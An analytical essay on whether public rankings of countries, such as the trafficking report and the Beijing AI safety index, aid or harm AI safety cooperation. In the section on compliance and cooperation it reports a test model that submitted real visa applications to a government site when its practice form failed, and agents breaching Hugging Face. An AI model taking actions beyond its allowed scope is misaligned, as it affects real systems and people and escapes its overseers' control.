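# Do public rankings of countries help or hurt international AI safety cooperation?

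## What is a public ranking of countries, and how is it meant to change their behaviour?

Governments, international bodies and private institutes publicly grade countries on many subjects, including corruption, press freedom, human trafficking, money laundering and the ease of running a business. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) cited a count of 178 such schemes and noted that the vast majority of those in use had appeared after 1990. Publishers usually want countries with poor grades to change their laws or conduct, and hope to achieve this mainly through reputation, with little or no use of sanctions. Since 2024, publishers have also graded countries on AI governance and safety.

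Suppose a respected body published a list grading every country on AI safety, meaning how well the country prevents AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Governments near the bottom might improve, ignore the list, or stop cooperating by declining questionnaires, keeping accidents quiet and skipping joint exercises. Any of these responses could be sensible for some government, depending on who draws up the list and how.

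### Four forms of grading

People use the word "ranking" loosely for all such schemes, but they take different forms. A strict ranking lists countries in order, each above or below the others. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, since discontinued, gave each economy a numbered place, so one could rise only if another fell. A tier system instead sorts countries into a few grades, with many countries in each grade and no order among them. The US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report sorts countries into three tiers, and in 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3 to warn countries close to the bottom.

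A black list names only the worst performers. The best known is that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In a peer review, experts from some countries or operators examine another one and report what they find, either publicly or in confidence. They need not give a grade. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, runs confidential reviews in which engineers from its member companies inspect one another's power stations.

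The designers of a scheme for grading countries must decide who sees the results, how fine the grades are, and what happens to a country that gets a bad one. These decisions are separate, though the common names for such schemes tend to combine them.

Publicity is the feature of a ranking that people notice. The State Department releases its trafficking report each summer with what Kelley and Simmons call "great fanfare", while the findings of a nuclear peer review go to the operator. Between these extremes, a ranker (the body that gives the grades) could show the results only to other governments, or could give a country a year to fix problems before publishing anything.

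How finely countries are graded determines what a country can do about its position. In a ranking, some country always comes last, however well they all behave, and two rivals can never both come first, whereas in a tier system every country can in principle reach Tier 1. Coarse grades also suit a ranker who wants to shame countries. Kelley and Simmons expect more pressure where a "bright line" separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. A black list or watch list draws such a line, but the gap between 61st and 64th place does not. However, coarse grades hide movement within a grade. About half of the 1,345 trafficking ratings that Kelley and Simmons counted were Tier 2, and a government could do a good deal better or worse within that tier without its grade changing.

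A bad grade may lead to almost nothing or to a serious loss. The United States has linked its trafficking tiers to foreign aid, but because of waivers and existing sanctions, a low tier has rarely led to new sanctions. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used 17 indicators compiled by other organisations and funded only countries that scored above the median. A place on the American watch list for intellectual property can bring an extra review outside the normal cycle. A ranker can also attach no penalty of its own and rely on banks and investors to avoid badly graded countries. Kelley and Simmons suggest that money-laundering black lists may work through this kind of market enforcement.

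These decisions are separate, so a designer can combine them in different ways. For example, a government could receive a detailed score in private while the public sees only a pass or a warning.

### How a grade is supposed to reach a policy

A grade is powerful partly because people can read it quickly. Kelley and Simmons point out that someone can scan a column of numbers in seconds, while the reports behind it might take weeks. Numbers also make it easier to compare countries and track changes over time, and once an average exists, people start to see it as a standard. Kelley and Simmons then describe three ways a grade might change what a government does.

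Rankings can also work through domestic pressure. Voters, campaigners and businesses can use a bad grade to criticise their government, and ministers who receive a good grade have a reason to protect it. After the State Department placed Honduras in Tier 2 in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* called on the government to do better, partly because the country might lose American cooperation and partly because the paper considered improvement a legal and moral duty. Officials may also review a policy in anticipation of a campaign.

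A grade can also embarrass the particular officials responsible. An environment minister may not mind a poor score for the country's schools but may care about one on the World Wildlife Fund's index of ecological footprints. The ranker does not need to be powerful, as long as the officials care about its opinion. Grades can also change office routine, as civil servants search records, assign staff to collect data and study earlier reports to learn what would raise the mark. Studying how to raise the mark can help or hurt, because a change that raises it does not always reduce the underlying harm.

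The third way a ranking can change a country's behaviour is by leading outsiders to put pressure on it. Credit rating agencies control little money themselves, yet a downgrade can lead investors to move capital out of a country. Other governments and aid agencies may also use a grade to apply their own pressure, as the Millennium Challenge Corporation did. For AI, outside pressure is probably the least dependable of the three routes. A bank that deals with a blacklisted country takes on legal risk and extra checks, but an investor who funds an AI company in a country with weak safety rules faces no obvious equivalent, and some investors might prefer to have the company there.

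Kelley and Simmons expect grades to exert pressure when a credible ranker monitors countries regularly, compares them with one another and publicises the results widely. A ranker can be credible without being powerful. They give the example of a world competitiveness index, which carries more weight coming from a Swiss institute than it would from a Russian one, although Switzerland has little power to coerce other countries. Regular monitoring matters because people behave differently when they know that someone is watching and will check again. Applying the same scrutiny to every country also makes it harder for any of them to complain of being singled out. In a later essay, *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2019), Kelley and Simmons put the most weight on repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their own reputation and their country's.

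### What AI safety cooperation consists of

International cooperation on AI safety is modest in late 2026. Governments have begun to share incident reports and are working towards common standards, and their technical institutes test AI systems together. Governments could still agree on limits that each side could verify.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, already runs a shared public record of harms from AI, the AI Incidents Monitor, for policymakers to use. Warnings about events that are not yet public are harder to arrange. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term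 for AI.) By the middle of November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting failures and near misses across borders. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) mentions plans for expert talks with Finland and Norway, but no timetable.

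Joint testing is further along. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network's third joint exercise. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led tests of AI agents, which are systems that can make a plan and use tools to carry it out. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. According to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the aim was to improve the science of testing agents and build common practices. The participants compared methods and did not grade countries.

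China does not belong to the network. Its counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represents the country in international discussions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, as of June 2025, the association did not test models itself, although some of its member institutions did. China and the United States may instead share testing methods directly, since their planned dialogue is supposed to include this, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

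The network now has a best-practice document for evaluating AI, which UK AISI (2026) presents as part of a shared international approach. The American member has been more guarded. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called the results of a network meeting in December 2025 a "preliminary consensus" and added that its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests. Developers of advanced AI also have a common reporting framework, which is the subject of the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Participants submit reports on how they manage risk, in a format meant to allow comparison.

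Verified limits have not gone beyond a political promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. A limit is verified only if each government can check that the other is keeping to it, which means letting a rival see things it would prefer to hide. Washington also seemed to have little appetite for binding rules. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls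 for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Compliance and cooperation

Compliance means that a state does what the ranker wants. Cooperation also requires states to tell one another things that make them look bad. A public grade can increase compliance but damage cooperation, and most of the disagreement about whether to grade countries on AI is about how often grades would do both.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a disclosure that the AI company Anthropic made in October 2026. A model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. The company itself reported the matter to the government. Other developers and governments can learn from this disclosure.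 But if a ranking marked countries down for each known incident, the disclosure would lower the American grade, and the country that looked safest might be the one whose companies search least for problems or say least about them. The ranking could award marks for disclosure instead, which would help, though governments would still have a reason to disclose the harmless cases first.

A ranker could not count on the law to fill the gap either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. The public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory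 reporting.

Kelley and Simmons's trafficking data contain a hint of the same problem. Until 2009 the State Department graded a country only if the department had reliable information about more than 100 trafficking cases there. Kelley and Simmons counted how many of ten types of data, seven of them unrelated to trafficking, were missing for each country. Each additional gap was associated with a 17 to 26 per cent lower rate of entry into the report, depending on the statistical model. Many of those gaps must reflect weak statistics offices rather than concealment, so this is not evidence that governments hid data to escape a grade. But countries about which less was known tended to stay ungraded for longer, which could give a government a reason to withhold data.

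The same case also offers a good argument for the other side, because monitoring made countries more transparent about trafficking. Before the State Department began its reports, most governments did not gather information on trafficking systematically or would not share it. Afterwards, American embassies built up contacts with foreign ministries, prosecutors, border police and campaign groups, and began to receive that information. Countries in the report were also more likely to pass criminal laws against trafficking. I would not expect these effects to carry over fully to AI. Trafficking leaves victims and witnesses whom an embassy can find without the government's help, but much of what matters for AI safety happens on a company's own computers, and outsiders may never hear of it unless someone there tells them.

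The distinction also matters when a government disputes its grade. Kelley and Simmons treat such disputes as a sign of influence, since a government has no need to denounce a list that it can ignore. That seems right about compliance, but the dispute may itself damage cooperation if the government also withdraws the officials who would have taken calls after an accident.

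## How are countries already ranked on AI safety?

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries out of 100 on AI safety. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related institutes in Beijing wrote it with state funding, under the computer scientist Yi Zeng. It came out on 7 February 2025, a few days before governments met in Paris for an AI summit. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada also scored above 60, and Peru came last with 15.8.

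### What the Beijing index counts

The ranking is meant to measure readiness, and its score combines six pillars made up of twelve dimensions. Most of the marks are for things a country has set up, published or signed. A country gains marks for having a national AI safety institute or a similar body, for laws and technical guidelines related to AI safety, and for research papers and patents found by searching databases for safety-related keywords.

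For international participation, the authors checked each country against ten events and documents. Some were acts of governments, such as the declaration that states signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. The others include a set of commitments by AI companies, three meetings of scientists, and a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which individuals signed. The United States took part in all ten, the United Kingdom in nine and China in seven. Russia's only credit is for the extinction statement, which involved no action by its government.

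Two of the pillars use other organizations' ratings and records. One, the "governance environment", combines the cybersecurity index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, with the number of AI incidents in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. More incidents mean a lower score, so the overall index already gives countries a reason not to disclose them. The monitor finds incidents mainly through news reports, so a country with a free press and many technology journalists will have more of them on record and score lower for it. Total incidents in the index's data rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in 2024, probably partly because journalists were writing much more about AI.

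The other borrowed pillar covers preparation for existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. It gives 60 per cent of the weight to government planning and 40 per cent to grades that the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, had given to AI companies. The assessment found no government with a strategy for such risks, so countries' scores differed only because of the company grades. Six companies in three countries had grades, all of them poor, from a D+ for Anthropic down to several Fs. A country could therefore earn marks for existential safety only if one of these companies was based there.

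### Does the index measure safety?

Russia scored 27.4, above Sweden (21.9), Denmark (19.1) and Belgium (17.1). Those three countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act came into force in August 2024. The act bans some uses of AI and places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Russia has no comparable law. But the ranking included only national laws, so it left out the AI Act. For Russia, it included amendments to the country's general law on information.

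Other countries' entries are also only loosely related to AI safety. The American one is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and Saudi Arabia's is a law against cybercrime. The authors acknowledge that most of the laws they found deal with cybersecurity and information security, and that few are specifically about AI safety. Yet countries gained marks for old cybersecurity laws, while Belgium did not gain those marks for being bound by the most extensive AI law in the world. Germany, which is bound by the same EU law, came ninth, helped by a national law on IT security and a national catalogue for assessing AI.

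Argentina came 13th, ahead of Italy and India, although it took part in none of the ten international activities and has no law or guideline on the authors' list. The authors counted its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution. But Argentina's security ministry set up the unit in 2024 to use AI against crime, which some people who worry about AI safety would consider a risk.

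National institutes seem to have a large effect on the ranking. The authors listed such bodies in nine countries, which are the top eight and Argentina. Scores below the top eight are close together. Only 12.1 points separate Argentina from Peru in 40th place, with 26 countries in between, so one more institute or law could move a country many places, and the exact rank means very little for most of the 40.

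The top of the list is easier to defend. The United Kingdom probably deserves a high place for its early creation of an institute that can test advanced models. But the index does not measure whether an institute can make a company submit to tests or delay a release. It also does not measure how the models built in a country behave, or how well AI companies protect their models from theft. Another government would most want to know these things before relying on that country's assurances.

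Zeng and his co-authors write that their assessment should help countries to recognise their own deficiencies, and is not meant to divide them into paragons and laggards, because no country can solve the problem alone. However, they also published a chart of all 40 overall scores in descending order. Their most useful finding, that no government had a plan for existential risks, did not require a ranking because it applied to every country assessed, from the United States in first place to Peru in last.

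### Where the same countries stand on other indices

Five months later, much the same team (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked China first in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, which scored 40 countries on 43 indicators of AI governance in general. They explain that the United States fell to second mainly because it had become more lenient about AI legislation. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on safe AI, and the country was still drafting new legislation. China rose because its policies were more stable. This time they did count the EU's AI Act.

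The AGILE Index also rewards things that have little to do with governing AI well. One of its four pillars measures AI development, including data centres, supercomputers and private investment. Another includes surveys of how much the public trusts AI and looks forward to using it, on which China does well and the United States does badly. The index counts this trust as part of effective governance. But people may also trust AI because they have heard little about its risks, in which case the index would reward a country for having an uninformed public.

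The order changes much more in a ranking based on human rights. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) produced it for the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, with funding that included Canadian and British government money. Researchers in each country answered up to 382 survey questions about laws, government programmes and campaign groups. Norway came first, the United States 27th and China 42nd. Belgium, second from last in the Beijing safety index, came 16th because Adams and colleagues counted EU law for member states. Peru, last in the Beijing index, came 34th, ahead of Singapore. Adams and colleagues did not assess Russia, Sweden or Denmark.

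Adams and colleagues score each country in five areas: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each area, government policy counts for 60 per cent, background conditions such as the rule of law for 30 per cent, and the work of civil society for 10 per cent. They average the five scores, then lower the result if there is credible evidence that the government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance or social scoring. They multiply the average by 0.96 for one kind of misuse, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three, and 0.90 for four or more.

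The five American scores average 57.35. The published score is 53.34, which is 7% lower and corresponds to the penalty for two documented kinds of misuse. China's average of 48.4 falls to about 43.6 under the maximum penalty of 10%. Adams and colleagues concede that, with a maximum this low, a government engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. They also concede that the penalty may fall harder on countries that are more open about their AI systems, because misuse is easier to find there.

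The results differ again on trust and safety alone, where China scored 64.2 and the United States 59.2. The United Kingdom, which has one of the best-known AI safety institutes, scored 66.0, well behind Bulgaria on 77.7. Bulgaria has no such institute but is bound by the AI Act. The Beijing index counts institutes but not EU law, while the index by Adams and colleagues gives a great deal of credit for EU law, so each favours a different group of countries.

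When a country had a policy in force on one of their topics, Adams and colleagues looked for evidence that the government was carrying it out, and found it in only 55 per cent of cases. This evidence was often a training course or a workshop. Only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies. The Beijing safety index has no comparable check.

The fourth index sorts countries into five tiers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, has published it every year since 2021, when it covered 30 countries. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covered 80 and ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. In May, the group's founder presented the 2026 results, which covered 90 countries. According to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), the United States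 fell to Tier III, while China, Russia and India were in Tier IV.

CAIDP uses twelve metrics, including whether a country has endorsed and carried out the OECD's AI principles, whether it has endorsed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and whether the public can take part in making AI policy. None of them covers testing or securing dangerous models. The American downgrade reflects the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its repeal of the earlier executive order. *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on Domination*, a Tech Policy Press article by the team behind the index, says the team had not seen a sharper reversal in any country's AI strategy in five years of publishing. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the country from falling below the middle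 of the list.

The table compares eight countries on three of these indices.

| Country | Beijing AI safety index, 2025 (place out of 40) | Responsible AI index, 2026 (place out of 135) | Democratic values index, 2026 (Tier I is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 27 | Tier III |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 | Tier I |
| China | 3 | 42 | Tier IV |
| Japan | 5 | 24 | Tier I |
| Canada | 7 | 25 | Tier I |
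| Germany | 9 | 6 | Tier II |
| India | 15 | 46 | Tier IV |
| Norway | 28 | 1 | Tier I |

The United States does well when a ranker counts what the country produces. Its researchers wrote 28 per cent of the AI safety papers in the Beijing count, and it set up a safety institute early. It does worse when a ranker looks for binding rights and international commitments, since it has no national law like the AI Act. Its results also depend on timing, because the Beijing index appeared less than three weeks after the change of president, and later indices had more of the new policy to record. Norway, by contrast, had no safety institute on the Beijing list and did not sign the Bletchley declaration, but it leads the responsible AI index. Its best marks there are for background conditions such as the rule of law and the share of low-carbon energy, though the latter has no obvious connection to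 whether an AI system is safe.

Each of these four criteria is defensible for its intended purpose, but problems arise when people treat them all as measures of which countries are safest. A government that dislikes its rank on one index can usually find another on which it ranks higher.

### Do readiness scores predict performance?

Nobody has yet tested whether countries with high AI readiness scores suffer fewer or milder AI accidents. The nearest comparison is in public health. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

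COVID-19 began to spread within months. By the end of 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest reported death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand, 35th on the index, had very few deaths. In *PLOS ONE* in 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared the index with early results in OECD countries and concluded that it did not predict how well those countries had responded. Najmul Haider and colleagues found in *Epidemiology & Infection* that year that the scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the disease or with how many people died.

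There were two reasons to doubt these early comparisons. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. They also tested more people and recorded deaths more completely, so a well-prepared country could look worse because it counted more of its cases and deaths. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in *BMJ Global Health*. They adjusted for age and used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which do not depend on how many people a country tests. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality.

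That result only partly supports the index. Some of the study's authors had helped to produce the index, and the link did not hold when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Age is also not the whole explanation. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* also took age into account and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Trust in government and in other people better predicted infection rates. Preparedness probably helped somewhat, but less than the scores suggested, and the index probably missed things that mattered more.

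An AI index would be harder to check. Researchers could correct for poor reporting of COVID-19 because almost every country keeps some record of deaths. No such independent count exists for harm from AI, so a country with a high score could appear to deserve it just because it reported little harm.

### How governments used their places

Governments quote indices before anyone has shown that they are reliable. On 26 February 2020, President Trump cited the health security ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the United States was the best prepared country in the world. AI indices have had similar uses, mostly in countries that did well.

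Saudi Arabia came 11th in the Beijing safety index. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reported the result as an achievement, which the kingdom attributed to its research, its governance framework and its part in international summits. The article also credited the country with 8.3 per cent of all AI safety research published globally. In the index, 8.3 per cent is the share of Saudi AI papers that concern safety. The index counted 217 Saudi safety papers out of about 33,000 from all 40 countries, or roughly 0.7 per cent. The mistake overstated the Saudi share more than tenfold, and readers would have had to open the index to notice it.

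The kingdom's AI authority has publicised other rankings too. Madhyamam's *Saudi Arabia secures third spot in global AI policy ranking* quotes the authority's president, who credited a third place in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory to the country's focus on regulation and ethics. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world* (2025) called a fifth place for growth in the AI sector a "national achievement". A government can easily use a growth ranking in the same way as a safety ranking, although rapid growth may make safety harder.

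Chinese media have taken a similar approach. When Zeng's team published the first AGILE Index in 2024, covering 14 countries, China came second to the United States. Global Times' *Chinese researchers release AI governance index, with China ranking in first echelon* (2024) put China's ranking in its headline, and Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, drawing on a Chinese report, went slightly further by calling China a leader. But Zeng also argued for cooperation. He told Global Times that no country could solve the problems of AI alone, and the index showed China, the United States and the United Kingdom working closely together on governance research.

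A newer Chinese index makes a stronger claim for China's policies. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave the United States 77.5 points and China 71.4, far ahead of everyone else. China came first on inclusiveness, which covers, among other things, releasing models that anyone can download and helping poorer countries with digital infrastructure. The centre presented the results as evidence of a distinctive "Chinese approach" to AI governance. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) repeated this claim and noted that the central government and the Shanghai authorities back the centre. The researchers still ranked the United States first, so the index was not simply flattering China. But they chose criteria on which China is strong, and American readers have little reason to accept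 those criteria as neutral.

No well-known study has traced a change in any country's AI policy to one of these indices. Press coverage shows officials celebrating good grades, but that isn't evidence that they passed laws to earn them. In the clearest case where a policy and a grade changed together, the policy changed first. The United States repealed its executive order and then lost its place in the AGILE Index. A country may not have to do much to keep a good grade. Canada remains in Tier I even though its proposed AI law failed in Parliament and CAIDP has urged the government to pass one.

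It may be too early to see an effect, since most of these indices date from 2024 or later. The AGILE Index has grown from 14 countries to 40, so a future study could test whether the 26 added countries changed their laws faster after receiving their first grade. It would have to separate the effect of the grade from that of the AI Act, which began to apply to many of the same countries at about the same time.

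## Did the US trafficking report change what governments did?

Kelley and Simmons tested whether the US trafficking report changed what governments did, a kind of test that nobody has yet run on the AI indices. The US State Department graded 79 countries on trafficking in 2001 and added others over the following years, so the researchers could compare governments that had received a grade with those that had not. The graded governments passed laws against trafficking much sooner. It is far less clear whether they caught more traffickers or helped more victims.

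### How the report works

The Trafficking in Persons (TIP) Report covers forced labour, forced prostitution and any commercial sex involving children, whether or not the victim crosses a border. Congress ordered it in 2000 and set four minimum standards for governments: ban trafficking, punish its worst forms as severely as other grave crimes, make the penalties stiff enough to deter, and make "serious and sustained efforts" to eliminate it. Governments that meet all four belong in Tier 1, those that fall short but are making significant efforts belong in Tier 2, and those that are not making such efforts belong in Tier 3. The tiers are based on effort, not the amount of trafficking, so a Tier 1 country can still have many victims. In 2019 the State Department graded 187 countries, and more than four in five fell short of the standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The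 State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report*, a briefing for members of Congress.

Congress found it hard to tell the many Tier 2 countries apart, so it ordered the watch list that first appeared in 2004. A country goes on this list if it has a very large or fast-growing number of victims and is not taking proportionate action, or if it cannot show that it did more than in the previous year. Some countries stayed on the list for years, and in 2008 Congress added an automatic downgrade. After two consecutive years on the list, a country must drop to Tier 3 unless it improves or the president grants a waiver. The first such downgrades came in 2013. Barbados is now close to a downgrade. It spent a second year on the list in 2026, having prosecuted nobody and identified no victims since 2021, according to The Rio Times' *Barbados Stays on Tier 2 Watch List* (2026).

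A government graded Tier 3 can lose its American aid, except humanitarian and trade-related aid. The United States can also vote against loans to that government at the International Monetary Fund and the development banks. But the president may waive all or part of the penalty in the national interest. From fiscal year 2004 to 2018, presidents imposed the full aid restrictions on only two to four countries a year, often ones such as North Korea, Iran and Cuba that already faced American sanctions. Saudi Arabia received a full waiver ten years in a row.

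Cuts have since become more common. President Trump restricted aid to 17 countries for 2019, more than any previous president. The Trump administration's *Presidential Determination With Respect to the Efforts of Foreign Governments* (2025) restricted aid to 15 governments for the 2026 fiscal year and fully waived the penalty for five others. Some of the 15 restrictions were partial. Venezuela, for instance, lost only military and peacekeeping aid.

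### Grades and new laws

Kelley and Simmons did their study when such cuts were still rare. They followed countries from 2000 to 2011 and recorded when each one fully criminalised trafficking. To count, a law had to cover both sex and labour trafficking, protect men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years. When the State Department began its reports, fewer than 10 per cent of countries had criminalised trafficking, and about 70 per cent had done so roughly a decade later. That rise by itself is weak evidence that the reports worked, because the United Nations adopted a protocol in 2000 that also required its members to criminalise trafficking, and 157 states had ratified it by late 2013.

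Kelley and Simmons used a Cox proportional hazards model to separate the effect of the grades from other influences. For each year, the model compares countries that pass their first law with those that still have none. It estimates a hazard ratio, which is how many times higher one group's rate of legislating is than another's among countries still without a law. The model held constant, among other things, whether a country had ratified the UN protocol, how many countries in its region already had a law, its civil liberties and the share of women in its parliament. Other versions added wealth, corruption, population, American aid and the number of anti-trafficking groups.

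Countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a hypothetical 3 per cent chance of passing a law each year, a hazard ratio of 3.6 would put the chance for a country in the report at about 10 per cent. After ten years, about 67 per cent of countries in the report would have a law, compared with 26 per cent of those outside it.

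The table applies the same invented baseline to the hazard ratios that Kelley and Simmons found for each grade.

| Grade | Hazard ratio, compared with ungraded countries | Share with a law after ten years (invented baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the report | 1.0 | 26% |
| Tier 1 | 3.4 | 65% |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Watch list | 4.9 | 77% |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 | 89% |

These estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 7 for being in the report at all, and about 4 to 14 for Tier 3. The Tier 2 result is the weakest and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But the difference between Tier 2 and the watch list is significant, which fits the idea that governments respond most when they fall below a clear line.

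Tier 1 countries legislated faster than Tier 2 countries, which may seem odd if governments act out of shame. Kelley and Simmons suggest that governments with the top grade wanted to keep it. Australia, for example, entered the report in Tier 1 in 2004 and did not fully criminalise trafficking until 2006. Another possibility is that Tier 1 contains many well-run states that would have passed a law anyway.

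A country's first fall to the watch list or Tier 3 also seems to have increased the rate of legislating, but only after a delay. The rate was not clearly higher after one year, but it was about 1.7 times as high after two years and 2.1 times as high after three. That is roughly how long a government might need to draft and pass a bill. Officials also noticed their grades. When Pakistan left the watch list, its interior ministry issued a press release that credited the minister by name and said the country's standing in the world had improved.

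### Did the grades cause the laws?

The State Department did not choose countries at random. If it had mostly criticised governments that were already about to legislate, the grades would seem effective even if they had no effect. Kelley and Simmons looked for signs of this. They found that countries that entered the report early tended to have worse trafficking problems and fewer gaps in their data. A country's wealth, its trade with the United States and the aid it received made no clear difference to how early it entered.

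Among countries in the report, the department gave bad grades more often to corrupt and repressive governments, and repressive governments were slower to legislate. This should make the effect of a bad grade look smaller than it was. However, bad grades were also more common in countries that had ratified the UN protocol or had more anti-trafficking groups, either of which could speed up a law. Kelley and Simmons checked that the results held after accounting for both. They found one case, Jordan, in which the department apparently used a watch-list grade to hurry along a law already in progress, but no general pattern of this kind.

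Their main results held up in several other checks. They removed the first four years of data, in case governments that had always intended to act were driving the result. They removed all EU members, since EU rules also require laws against trafficking. They also removed countries that had stayed in Tier 1 or Tier 3 throughout, leaving those whose grades could more plausibly have been different.

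American aid does not seem to explain the result either. Aid alone had little effect on legislation, and countries that passed laws did not receive more of it afterwards. Being in the report was associated with faster legislation even among countries that received no aid from the US.

The comparison with ungraded countries is the weakest part of the study. Because of the 100-case threshold that applied until 2009, ungraded countries may have had less trafficking, or known less about it, and so had less reason to pass a law. Kelley and Simmons had a measure of trafficking severity, but it came from a single 2006 UN report and did not change from year to year. When they included it, the model no longer met the assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time, so they left it out of their main results. Almost every country was also in the report by the end of the period, so few ungraded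 countries were left for comparison.

Comparing countries in different tiers avoids this problem, because the report covered all of them. But a bad grade usually came with visits and requests from American diplomats, so the grade's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the diplomacy. Kelley and Simmons write that their statistics "cannot establish causality definitively".

For her 2017 book, *Scorecard Diplomacy*, Kelley and her colleagues reran the earlier analysis and tested other explanations, such as American grants for anti-trafficking work and contact with American officials. They still found that graded countries legislated sooner. Kelley had co-written the original study, so this was not an independent replication. The book also draws on leaked embassy cables, a worldwide survey of anti-trafficking groups and 15 country case studies, which are more helpful for understanding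 how the grades worked. In the cables, foreign officials complain about their grades, ask how to improve them and worry about their country's image, while American diplomats advise them on what to change.

The grades probably sped up many laws, although the true effect could be well below a factor of 3.6. A powerful government with an embassy in most capitals also backed those grades. A private institute that publishes an AI index has no comparable backing, so its grades would probably have less effect.

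### What happened after the laws passed

Kelley and Simmons studied laws partly because they are relatively easy to observe, and they accept that passing a law is easier than enforcing it. According to the State Department's figures, trafficking prosecutions worldwide rose from about 8,000 in 2003 to about 11,000 in 2018, and convictions rose from about 2,800 to 7,500. Governments identified about 31,000 victims in 2008 and about 86,000 in 2018.

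These increases are hard to interpret because countries count cases differently and their reporting has changed. Even taken at face value, the figures show prosecutions rising by less than half over a period when most countries passed laws against trafficking. The number of identified victims also remained a tiny fraction of the department's estimate of 24.9 million people in trafficking.

No study has isolated the grades' effect on enforcement as carefully as Kelley and Simmons isolated their effect on laws. Alese Wooditch, in *The Efficacy of the Trafficking in Persons Report* (2011), found little overall improvement in countries' tiers during the report's first decade. But Congress kept adding to the criteria, so a country could improve without moving up a tier. South Korea still rose from Tier 3 in 2001 to Tier 1 in 2002, and Israel completed the same rise in 2012. North Korea was in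 the lowest tier for the 24th consecutive year in 2026, according to Han (2026), in *US Designates North Korea as Worst Human Trafficking Nation*.

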